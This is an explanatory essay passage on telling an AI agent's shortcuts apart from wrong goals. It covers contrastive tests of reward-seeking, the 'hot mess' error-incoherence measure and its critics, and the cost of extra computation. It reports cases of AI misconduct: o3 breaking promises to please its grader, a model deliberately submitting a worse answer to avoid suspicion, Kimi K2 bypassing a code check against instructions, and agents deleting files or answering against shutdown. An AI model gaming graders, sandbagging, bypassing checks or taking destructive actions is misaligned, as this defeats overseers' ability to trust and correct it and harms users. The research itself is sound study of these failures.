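The opposite test keeps the computation fixed and changes the objective. Raising the penalty for a slide would not affect the pavement robot, whose planner never uses that number, but it would slow down a robot with a full planner and too low a penalty. If an agent's behavior stays the same when its objective changes, that can be evidence of a shortcut.

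Researchers can change what a language model believes about its objective, though nobody can edit the objective itself this directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models trained by reinforcement learning pursue what their developers intended or the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores their work. The two kinds of model behave the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

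To tell them apart, the researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents that describe what the grader rewards. They used training instead of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognise a test. The documents never describe a model acting on the grader's preferences, because the copies might then just imitate it.

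Changing one belief isn't enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore give each copy contrastive beliefs. In one copy the grader prefers a behaviour *f* and another party, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. In the other copy they swap preferences. The measure is

$$\Delta_f=\text{logit}\,R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

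where *R* is how often the model does *f*, and the subscripts give what the grader *G* and the developer *D* prefer. The logit of a rate *R* is log(*R*/(1 − *R*)), which stops differences from shrinking near 0 and 100 percent. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

They first tried this on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It nearly always identified the right party on four sets of coding tasks, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of them.

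They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and must then either keep its word or break it to finish the job. These are the percentages of runs in which it broke the promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Δ |
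|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

If the late version broke promises only because it didn't think the matter through, it should have broken them about equally often under both sets of beliefs. The 78-point difference means that its beliefs about the grader mattered a great deal. Højmark and colleagues found that the change wasn't adequately explained by the late version remembering the documents better, or by it recalling more of them because it reasoned for longer.

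A shortcut could still explain some of their transcripts. In one, the model recalled what both the developers and the grader wanted and followed the grader, but in another, about coding style, it recalled only the grader's preference. A model that forgets what its developers want will follow the grader without having chosen to go against the developers. The test also doesn't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

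### Combining the two tests

Someone who has the time can run an agent with its original objective and with a corrected one, each with and without extra computation. Dividing up a loss requires the same four combinations, but here the pattern matters more than the total. The figures below are invented percentages of runs that end in harm.

| No change | More computation | Corrected objective | Both | Suggested cause |
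|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 40 | 5 | A shortcut |
| 40 | 40 | 5 | 5 | A wrong goal |
| 40 | 70 | 5 | 5 | A wrong goal that extra computation serves |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 5 | A shortcut and a wrong goal, either of which is enough to cause the harm |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 | A shortcut and a wrong goal that cause harm only together |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | Missing information, or a fault that neither change reached |

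A shortcut and a wrong goal can occur together, each enough to cause the harm by itself, and this case is easy to miss. Suppose the pavement robot's planner leaves slides out of its calculations and its designers also set the penalty for a slide far too low. Switching to a full planner would not slow the robot, because the penalty would still be too low, and raising the penalty alone would have no effect, because the planner would still leave slides out. Engineers who tried one change at a time would see no improvement and might start looking for a missing fact.

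A shortcut and a wrong goal might cause harm only when they occur together. For example, an email assistant might be inclined to clear out old messages, and compaction might have dropped the user's rule against deleting anything. Restoring the rule would stop the deletions, and so would removing the inclination. An engineer who restored the rule and stopped testing would miss the inclination.

Real results are noisier than these. With 100 runs of each version, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 10 points.

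A harm rate can also hide how an agent avoided doing harm. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, split the rate into two factors:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{reaches a decision})\times P(\text{chooses harm, given a decision})$$

Researchers gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct conflicts in which it could protect a goal only by doing something harmful. Some conflicts were a choice between two lettered options, while others took place in a simulated mailbox where the model had to discover the facts. The harm rate was low in the mailbox and similar settings, mostly because the model never reached a decision rather than because it refused.

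Suppose one agent reaches a decision in 10 percent of runs and chooses harm in 60 percent of those, while another reaches a decision in every run and chooses harm in 6 percent. Both cause harm in 6 percent of runs. If extra time let the first agent decide in every run, its harm rate would rise to 60 percent, while the second agent's would stay at 6 percent. The extra time wouldn't have changed the first agent's preferences, though a tester who recorded only the harm rate might think it had.

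### When the tests mislead

More thinking can make a model's answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it thought briefly, but only 85 to 90 percent accurate when it thought for longer. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent for its shortest answers to 30 percent for its longest. But R1's longest answers may have been long because it was already confused, so the Opus result is better evidence that extra thinking lowers accuracy.

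In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor. When it reasoned more, it gave more weight to sleep and stress and became less accurate. Showing it examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this. A tester who saw the errors continue or grow with more reasoning might wrongly blame the model's objective, when the cause was poor reasoning and a lack of examples.

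An agent may also use extra time to open files or run tests, which can give it information it lacked. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the project's history and the ready-made test environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of correct responses fell from 65 to 50 percent. If an agent improves only after finding this kind of information, its original problem was not having it. Testers can rule this out by giving both versions of the agent the same facts, or by not letting it look anything up during the extra time.

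A model may also do badly on purpose. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse one, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This would look like a lack of ability to someone who saw only the output, and more thinking time wouldn't have improved the score.

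Even deliberate underperformance can result from a misunderstanding. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on investigating alarming behaviour by AI models, describes a maths test with documentation saying that too high a score would affect the model's deployment. DeepSeek R1 often took this as an instruction to do badly. The post lists ten such cases that turned out, on closer study, to have an innocent explanation.

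The same researchers studied a case that is hard to classify as either a shortcut or a wrong goal. They asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add a type checker, a tool that looks for a certain kind of programming error, to existing code and then commit the change. The code already contained many such errors, which blocked the commit. In 13 percent of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. Its reasoning often mentioned how much work it would take to fix the errors, and it bypassed the check less often when there were fewer of them. When the researchers described the situation as someone else's, the model never advised leaving the errors alone.

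The paper *Model Incrimination* attributes the workarounds to a real tendency to choose whatever takes less effort. If so, the model took a shortcut because it gave more weight to saving effort than its user did, and that weight is part of its objective. A larger computing budget wouldn't help, because the model would still tend to choose the option that takes less effort.

The researchers also let the model choose how broadly someone would review its work. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating, so they found no sign that it was hiding anything, though they note that it may have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice. They call an action misaligned only if the system knew it was going against the user's wishes. Whether the goal was wrong is a separate question, since the boat in CoastRunners had a wrong goal but deceived no one.

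Investigators can't run any of these tests on most accidents outside the laboratory. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says they need at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time, and even these may not be enough if the agent was using live websites. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of AI systems apparently working against their users, says an agent that deletes the wrong files might have a conflicting objective or might have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The researchers had their classifier treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but the counts therefore can't show how many of those cases were shortcuts.

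### Does more reasoning reduce harm?

If shortcuts cause much of the harm that language models do, then letting the models reason for longer should often reduce it. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found such an effect in dilemmas where honesty costs money, such as whether to correct a manager who has praised the wrong person. When models had to answer at once, they favoured honesty about 80 percent of the time. They were more likely to choose it after reasoning, and the likelihood generally rose the longer they reasoned. This held for several model families.

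But the models may not have reached honest answers through their reasoning. Yuan and colleagues removed the final decision from samples of one model's reasoning and asked another model to predict it. The predictions were about 97 percent accurate when the decision was honest, but 53 percent accurate, hardly better than guessing, when it was deceptive. Rewording the question or running the model again also changed many deceptive answers to honest ones, while honest answers rarely changed. The researchers suggest that deceptive answers are less stable, so almost any disturbance tends to push the model back towards honesty.

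This weakens the test that adds computation. If a reworded question reduces harm as much as longer reasoning does, an improvement after longer reasoning doesn't show that the model had skipped a calculation. Researchers could check this by including a group that gets a reworded question and no extra reasoning. The study also measured only what the models recommended, and an agent with tools might act differently.

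Gema and colleagues found less consistent effects. They asked models how they felt about being switched off, and the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted it fell from 60 to 47 percent as the model reasoned for longer. For o3, the share rose from 72 to 76 percent. Most of their other safety questions showed flat or noisy trends. More reasoning made little difference to needless code changes, and in the studies of faulty scoring it slightly increased cheating on average. So it doesn't seem safe to assume that a harmful model merely needs more time to think. Anyone relying on longer reasoning as a safeguard would have to test it on the particular model and task, at several lengths of reasoning.

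### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, could help where behaviour is ambiguous. If a model deletes a user's files, researchers could look for signs that the rule against deleting was active inside it at the time. If they found none, the model had probably lost the rule or failed to retrieve it. If the rule was active, the fault more likely lay in how the model weighed it or in the model's goal.

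Researchers have already done something similar for graders. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, both the model's behaviour and its training reward changed. This is stronger evidence than monitoring alone because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour.

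*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) warns that a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal state, may seem to detect an intention to deceive when it only detects false statements. The researchers tested this on cases where a model says false things harmlessly because its instructions call for it, as in role-play. They also recommend checking that an intervention changes the behaviour in question more than it changes closely related behaviour. Otherwise, if an intervention stopped an agent from deleting files by making it worse at everything, researchers could wrongly conclude that they had found a harmful goal.

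Finding a rule inside a model also doesn't prove that the model used it, because an answer can state a requirement and still not follow it, as a few of Jo's car-wash answers did.

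## What consistent and inconsistent errors reveal

Investigators often lack the time and access to change an agent's objective or its computation. It is much easier to give the agent the same task many times and see whether it fails the same way. The reasoning is that an agent with a wrong goal should keep pursuing the same bad outcome, while one that loses track of its task should fail differently each time.

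*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a measurement. It contrasts an AI that systematically pursues an unintended goal with a "hot mess", whose actions serve no goal. The measure can't separate wrong goals from shortcuts, because many shortcuts produce the same error every time.

The phrase comes from a 2023 blog post by Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, who doubted that more intelligent agents pursue their goals more consistently. Of eleven scientists, some ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and the others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. But the scientists disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that sensible actions can look incoherent to people who don't understand them. The 2026 study measured models'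 errors instead of relying on opinions.

### How the measure works

Hägele and colleagues borrow the split between bias and variance from the study of prediction, with repeated attempts by one model in place of different samples of data:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}\qquad\qquad\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

A model's error-incoherence is 0 if it gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, and 1 if its errors are all variance. Researchers compare the first case to the classic fear of a misaligned AI.

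Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and A is correct. We can write them as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and score each attempt by adding up its squared differences from (1, 0, 0). A right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2. If a model answers A eight times and B once, its average error is 2/9, or 0.222. Its average answer is (0.889, 0.111, 0), and the squared differences between this average and the correct answer add up to 0.025. This is the squared bias. The remaining 0.198 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.198/0.222, or 0.89.

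If the model instead answers B eight times and A once, the variance is still 0.198, but the error is 1.778 and the error-incoherence is only 0.11. Both models strayed from their usual answer once in nine attempts. The scores differ because one model is usually right and the other is usually wrong. In fact, if a model gives only the right answer, with probability *p*, and one particular wrong answer, its error-incoherence on that question is

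$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{2(1-p)}=p$$

which is simply how often it is right.

The logarithmic measure of error that Hägele and colleagues use for their main results makes this effect stronger. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran invented sets of nine answers through Hägele and colleagues' code. The table shows the results beside the scores for squared error.

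| Answers of A (right) | Answers of B | Answers of C | Error-incoherence, squared error | Error-incoherence, logarithmic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.940 |

With the logarithmic version, a model whose most common answer is right scores close to 1, however rarely it makes a mistake.

Hägele and colleagues calculate error-incoherence for a whole set of questions by dividing the total variance by the total error. They use squared error for pass-or-fail software tests. In that case, if we pick one of the model's failures at random, the error-incoherence is how often, on average, the model passes that same test across all its runs. This measure doesn't show why the model failed.

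### What the study found

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and companies have since released much stronger models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, exam questions in many subjects, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question or repair. For the standard multiple-choice tests, they sampled three answers to each of ten versions of the prompt, which had different worked examples.

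On all these tasks, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

The results for model size were mixed. When the researchers grouped exam questions by how much reasoning they took, larger models' errors were more consistent on the easy questions. On the hardest group, errors tended to become less consistent with size in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, but not in Llama 3.

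Setting a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4. Ensembling, which combines several attempts, had a larger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. In theory, averaging divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged, and the results matched this. The model in the table that split its answers 4, 3 and 2 has a squared bias of 0.469 and a variance of 0.642. Averaging ten attempts would cut the variance to 0.064 and the error-incoherence from 0.58 to 0.12. Hägele and colleagues note that ensembling may be impractical when actions are irreversible. For example, an agent that has deleted someone's files can't average that action with nine others.

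The researchers also trained small neural networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

### Objections and revisions

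The study met strong criticism on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often discuss new work. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that "incoherence" normally means that an agent's goals or reasoning don't fit together, while the study measures only how errors divide into consistent and inconsistent ones. By that measure, a broken program that always prints the same answer is perfectly coherent, and a powerful model that is almost always right can be almost entirely incoherent if its few mistakes are inconsistent.

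A high score also does not make an agent harmless. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out in 2023 that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of it used coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that uses 80 percent of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that uses 30 percent coherently has an effectiveness of 30.

The post also argues that a consistent error can come from a lack of ability. Some of the small networks stalled on the way to the lowest point, which added to their bias even though they were not heading for a different point. The variance in that experiment is also hard to interpret. The networks always chose their most likely output, so each would repeat the same path from the same starting point, and the variation came from the 4,096 different starting points.

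The post notes that in four of the five groups of questions, error-incoherence fell as Gemma 3 models grew, and that in the hardest group it rose only slightly. A co-author of the study replied that two of its three lines of evidence show a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. But those two are the opinion survey and the small networks, and the evidence from actual language models is mixed.

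Graham and colleagues found another problem with the trend on hard questions, which is that a model's score can rise even when its answers vary less. The logarithmic score for a set of questions is roughly the number of times a model departs from its usual answer, divided by the number of times it is wrong. For example, a weak model might answer ten questions ten times each, getting five wrong every time and the other five right eight times out of ten. It departs from its usual answer 10 times and is wrong 60 times, so it scores about 0.17. A better model that gets nine questions right every time and the tenth right eight times out of ten departs from its usual answer only twice, but scores about 1. When Graham and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers to the hardest exam questions, larger models did so less often in all three families.

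That calculation doesn't explain the difference between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, because accuracy hardly differed between them. Another LessWrong critic suggested that a long argument may make more of the answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model is reasoning. A model may also reason for longer because it is already wavering. The experiment with reasoning budgets is the better test of cause and effect because the researchers set the budget. In that experiment, more reasoning usually made errors slightly more consistent.

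The authors accepted some of the criticism. One agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They changed the term to "error-incoherence", and one apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post. In the post, they had called the results "evidence" that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of unintended goals. In the revised version, they call the results "a piece of evidence" and acknowledge that the measure requires a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can show about hidden or open-ended goals.

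Hägele and colleagues stood by their main argument. One author replied that if a model's errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues is less likely to persist across copies of the model or over time. They make an exception for bad goals that developers reward by mistake, which a model may pursue quite consistently, so they think reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

### Shortcuts that fail the same way every time

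The pavement robot always ignores slides. If testers put it on the same street 30 times, it will choose to go fast every time, and its error-incoherence will be 0. Hägele and colleagues associate that score with classic misalignment, but the robot's cost function is correct.

Testers could score the robot's trips instead of its choices. It slides into the street on about one fast trip in ten, so about 90 percent of trips go well and the error-incoherence is about 0.9. The robot has the same fault and behaves the same way in both tests, and the variation comes from the pavement.

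Many engineering shortcuts are fixed rules, so they give the same result whenever the same situation arises. Ariane 5's backup unit didn't help because it ran the same calculation. Ensembling has the same weakness, since averaging a hundred plans from a planner that never considers slides still gives a plan that doesn't account for them.

Learned cues can cause equally consistent errors. In Jo's car-wash tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always got the plain question wrong, so its error-incoherence was 0. Adding facts about the user would raise this score to 0.3, and telling the model to write down the task first would raise it to 0.85. By this measure, the model looked less like a misaligned agent and more like a hot mess as its answers improved.

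*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" if a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 random samples and when it answers without random sampling. Someone who checks a model by asking it again would not detect such an error.

Whether a shortcut looks consistent also depends on what testers vary. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B favoured walking to the car wash at short distances and driving from about a kilometre. If testers repeat the 50-metre question, the error looks like bias. If they mix short and long distances, the same habit produces some right answers and some wrong ones. The ten versions of each prompt in Hägele and colleagues' multiple-choice tests could also make a consistent shortcut look inconsistent, since a model might answer each version the same way every time but give different answers across versions.

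Graham and colleagues separated the variation caused by a prompt's wording from the variation between repeats of the same prompt. They asked 20 factual questions in three versions, one offering a tip, one making a threat and one doing neither, and repeated each version 20 times. Where a model's answers varied appreciably, most of the variation was between repeats of the same version.

Other shortcuts cause inconsistent errors. A planner that simulates only a few possible futures will include the dangerous one in some runs and miss it in others. Context compaction writes a different summary each time, and some summaries keep a rule that others lose. In the simulated inbox, the agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, which would give an error-incoherence of 0.7 if we count each session as either a success or a failure.

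### Wrong goals that show up only sometimes

A wrong goal doesn't always produce the same behaviour either. Researchers found that Kimi K2 Thinking tends to save effort, but this tendency led it to bypass a code check in only 13 percent of runs, so its error-incoherence would be 0.87. Someone who relied on that score would probably dismiss the bypasses as random slips.

Graham and colleagues studied models that researchers had deliberately trained on bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws. Such training can make a model express harmful aims on unrelated topics. The team chose 175 clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another model sort the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold at the same time.

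Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, rarely contradicted themselves, averaging the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question. The model trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4, and it gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. Training gave it harmful tendencies, but it expressed them inconsistently. Some of the inconsistency may reflect general damage to its abilities, since it also lost 16 points on a test of school mathematics. Graham and colleagues doubt that such models are good stand-ins for an AI that pursues a bad goal coherently.

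An agent may also vary its behaviour for a reason. A poker player who bluffs unpredictably may be playing very well, and a model that sabotaged one job in twenty to avoid suspicion would have an error-incoherence of 0.95. In reply to a similar objection, one of the study's authors said that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about a particular unwanted outcome. But the test would detect this only if the model acted on its goal during the sampled runs. If it did so once in a thousand runs, a sample of 30 would miss it 97 percent of the time.

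Sometimes an agent's answers vary more because of the question than because of the agent. A model may read an ambiguous request differently on different attempts, or have no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues describe a study in which models had to choose which country's citizens to save and didn't always choose the same country. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

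### Combining repetition with other tests

Repeated sampling shows how much an agent's errors would shrink if someone averaged its attempts, but it doesn't reveal what causes them. Consistent errors (bias) can come from a wrong goal, missing information or a shortcut that always leaves out the same thing. Inconsistent errors (variance) can come from a shortcut that works only some of the time or a goal that the agent pursues unreliably.

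A LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, distinguishes agents that lose information they once had, agents that fail to look for information they could easily get, and agents that take everything into account and still choose the harmful action. It proposes adding experiments in which testers first put the lost information back just before the decision, then give the agent a way to ask for more. The post attributes any failures that remain to the agent's values. It predicts that lost information causes most of the inconsistency in long tasks, but doesn't test this.

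Chen's experiments with pinned rules support part of the proposal, since restoring a lost rule stopped the violations. But the proposal goes too far in blaming values for whatever errors remain. In the car-wash question, the model has all the information it needs, but it can still follow the wrong cue.

A tester could instead run the original agent many times, give it more computation or restore its full history, and run it many times again:

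| Errors in the original agent | Errors after the change | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| The same each time | Mostly gone | A fixed shortcut, such as ignoring one outcome |
| The same each time | Unchanged | A wrong goal, missing information, or a shortcut that the change didn't reach |
| Different each time | Mostly gone | A shortcut that varies, such as losing a rule from some summaries |
| Different each time | Unchanged | A goal pursued unreliably, an unclear request, or indifference |

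The tester should report bias and variance separately, because both can fall without changing their ratio. If extra computation halves both, the agent does half as much harm, but its error-incoherence stays the same.

Inconsistent errors also make it easier to look for a cause, because the tester can compare the runs that went wrong with those that didn't. Chen could do this with compaction because some summaries kept a rule and others dropped it. The pavement robot goes fast on every trip, so a tester has to change something to get runs that differ.

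## Deciding when to spend more computation

The pavement robot's designers fixed in advance how much it would compute. An agent can instead decide case by case, by comparing the likely benefit of more thinking with the time and other resources it would take. This works only if the agent values both correctly and the comparison doesn't use more computation than it saves.

### The value of computation

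Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a theory of such decisions, called rational metareasoning, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). It treats a computation as something the agent can choose to do, with a benefit and a cost. Suppose the agent has beliefs *b*, and a computation *c* would change them to *b′*. If the agent will act straight afterwards, the value of the computation is

$$VOC(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b']\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]-\text{cost}(c)$$

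where *U*(*a*) is how good the result of action *a* turns out to be. The first term is the expected value of the action the agent will choose after computing, and the second is the value of the action it would choose now. A computation that can't change the choice has no benefit, however much it teaches the agent. When no computation has a positive value, *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the agent should stop and act.

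Suppose an agent is about to delete some old files. There is a 2 percent chance that they are the only copy of something important, in which case the deletion causes an irreversible loss of 1,000. A check that costs 5 catches 90 percent of such cases, and cancelling the deletion costs nothing. The check prevents an expected loss of

$$0.02\times0.9\times1{,}000=18$$

so its value after subtracting the cost is 13, and the agent should run it.

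*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that the best policy, on average, never spends more on computation than perfect information would be worth. Perfect information about the files would be worth 20, because it would prevent every loss. If each check subtracts 5 from the outcome's value, the agent should run no more than four on average.

### A wrong price on thinking

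Suppose the agent counts only a tenth of the loss, perhaps because the files belong to someone other than its user. The agent then values the check at 0.02 × 0.9 × 100 = 1.8, which is less than 5, so it skips the check. Over a thousand deletions, skipping the check saves 5,000 but causes about 18 more losses of 1,000 each.

The fault is in the agent's objective, which undervalues the loss. The agent worked out the value of the check correctly from that objective, and would skip the check if it counted less than about 28 percent (5/18) of the loss. An observer would probably call the result a shortcut failure, because the agent saved time by skipping a quick check.

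The agent would make the same mistake if it gave too much weight to saving computation. If its training had taught it to weigh the check's computation at 20 instead of 5, it would skip the check even though it counted the loss in full. Kimi K2 Thinking may have been making this mistake when it bypassed a code check to avoid effort.

Testing an agent by giving it more computing power can also be misleading when the agent skips a check because it undervalues other people's files. If faster hardware cut the penalty for running the check to 1, the agent would run it and most of the harm would disappear, as it would with an ordinary shortcut. But the agent would still undervalue the files, and it would skip the next check that carried a penalty of 2. A tester who also corrected the objective would find that either change stops the harm.

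Some harms from shortcuts still don't come from wrong goals. If the agent put the chance of a loss too low, at 0.2 percent, the check would again seem to be worth 1.8, but the cause would be a shortcut if the agent could have worked out the true chance from its data, and missing information if it couldn't. The pavement robot never weighs whether considering a slide is worthwhile, so it can't give the wrong weight to computation in that decision. Its designers may have done so, if they chose the simplified model for its speed and ignored the risk to people in the road.

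An agent that prices its computation correctly can still do harm, and so can the best program for a given machine. If the check really cost 20, skipping it would be correct, but people might reasonably object if the agent's owner saved the 20 and a stranger lost the 1,000.

### The regress

To decide whether to run the check, the agent needs to estimate the chance of a loss, the size of the loss and the reliability of the check. If making these estimates takes more computation than the check itself, it would be more efficient just to run the check. The agent could first work out whether the estimates are worth making, but that takes computation too, so it would face the same decision again, without end.

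Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best computation is often harder than the original problem. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that several versions of this choice are computationally hard. In one, a newspaper company has five hours to improve the delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much it would save for each hour spent on each city. The most it can save is 2.5, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours it could save 4, but only by spending all of them on the third city, so one extra hour changes the whole plan. Finding the best division of time is NP-complete in general.

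Deciding when to compute more becomes easy if each extra hour of computation always improves the result less than the hour before. Conitzer and Sandholm note that this condition often fails, because many programs make no progress during setup and then improve their results quickly.

Uncertainty about what the computation will reveal makes the choice harder. In one example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites but has time for only some of the tests. It should test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. Choosing the first test in such problems is NP-hard even when each test is extremely simple. When the agent must choose tests to find out what state the world is in, the problem is PSPACE-hard in general.

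Russell and Wefald used an approximation in which the agent assumes that it will do at most one more computation before acting. Hay and colleagues show that this tends to make the agent stop too early. Suppose the check on the files has two steps, each of which lowers the payoff by 2.5. The first finds where a backup should be, and the second tests whether the backup works. If neither step can change the decision by itself, the agent judges each one worthless and deletes the files without checking, even though the steps together are worth 18. An agent using the approximation never continues computing when the best policy would stop. Stopping too early is the more worrying mistake for an agent that can do irreversible damage.

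Russell and Subramanian's idea of choosing a program instead of individual actions also answers the regress, because the designers do the computationally intensive reasoning once and give the agent a rule that takes little computation to apply. The best program may be as hard to find as a good toolbox of heuristics, but a rule can be useful without being the best.

### Cheap triggers, fixed checks and defaults

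Irreversibility is a useful trigger for extra checks because an agent program can recognise many irreversible actions, such as deletions and payments, without estimating any probabilities. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early action nobody can undo limits every later correction, so its harm includes what follows from it. Agents don't reliably pause on their own. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions escalated from archiving selected items to a sweeping deletion, and the model carried out the deletion and reported success.

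*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested such a trigger on agents that users had falsely accused of making mistakes. Some agents responded by damaging correct work. A gate in the agent program held back destructive commands until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time, and this reduced the damage by about 72 percent. A written rule requiring the agent to find evidence first reduced it by about 69 percent and also prevented more false confessions. But the gate can stop the damage even after the agent has accepted a false accusation.

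Fixed checks can also catch errors that an agent has no reason to suspect. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) studied simple tests that run before a shell command or code edit takes effect. Checking that a command was valid and that the program it called existed caught half of all errors and never blocked a correct command. A stricter policy of blocking uncertain cases caught 95.8 percent of errors but also blocked 7 percent of correct commands. These false alarms count against the check. If each counts as 20 in the deletion example, they add about 1.4 to the 5 already counted for running the check, which is still clearly worthwhile. If each counts as 200, they add almost 14, and the check is no longer worth running.

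Sometimes a tool's output signals that the agent should check further before acting. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a flight for a named customer. The search showed one reservation but reported two matches, and the agent could see the second with one more search. On average, 36 older agents went ahead with the request in 54 percent of runs, compared with 20 percent when the search listed both reservations. Most of these agents could report the number of matches when asked, so they had the warning but didn't follow it up.

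At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in under 10 percent of runs, compared with over 90 percent at high effort. At high effort it acted in under 5 percent of runs with two matches but in nearly all runs with one, so it had become more selective, not just more cautious. The newest models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, opened the second record every time and never went ahead.

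Even these models acted almost every time when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent has no way to look up whether there are one or two matching records, it must act equally often in both situations unless it asks the user. Metareasoning cannot remove this limit, but a better lookup tool can. In a simulated shop with two customers who shared a name and postcode, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations when the lookup returned the wrong customer first. When the lookup also required the customer's street and the user knew it, agents completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and postcode.

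When a check is inconclusive, an agent can fall back on a conservative default. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, quoted in *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), reports that the model instead tended to assume actions were "allowed unless they are explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". Its rate of destructive behaviour in internal simulations was 0.019 percent, up from 0.003 percent for GPT-5.5.

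As a stricter default, Zhao and colleagues instructed agents to do only what the user's words authorised. The agents then acted on 9 percent of the ambiguous requests, down from 54 percent, but most also became much less likely to act when there was only one match and no reason to stop. Another option is to make the action reversible, so that a mistake does less harm. In a test with 13 of the older agents, those that had been holding back acted more often when they had an undo tool. But most didn't reliably tell the user about the second match, and a user who doesn't know about a mistake can't ask the agent to undo it.

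### Models that choose their own effort

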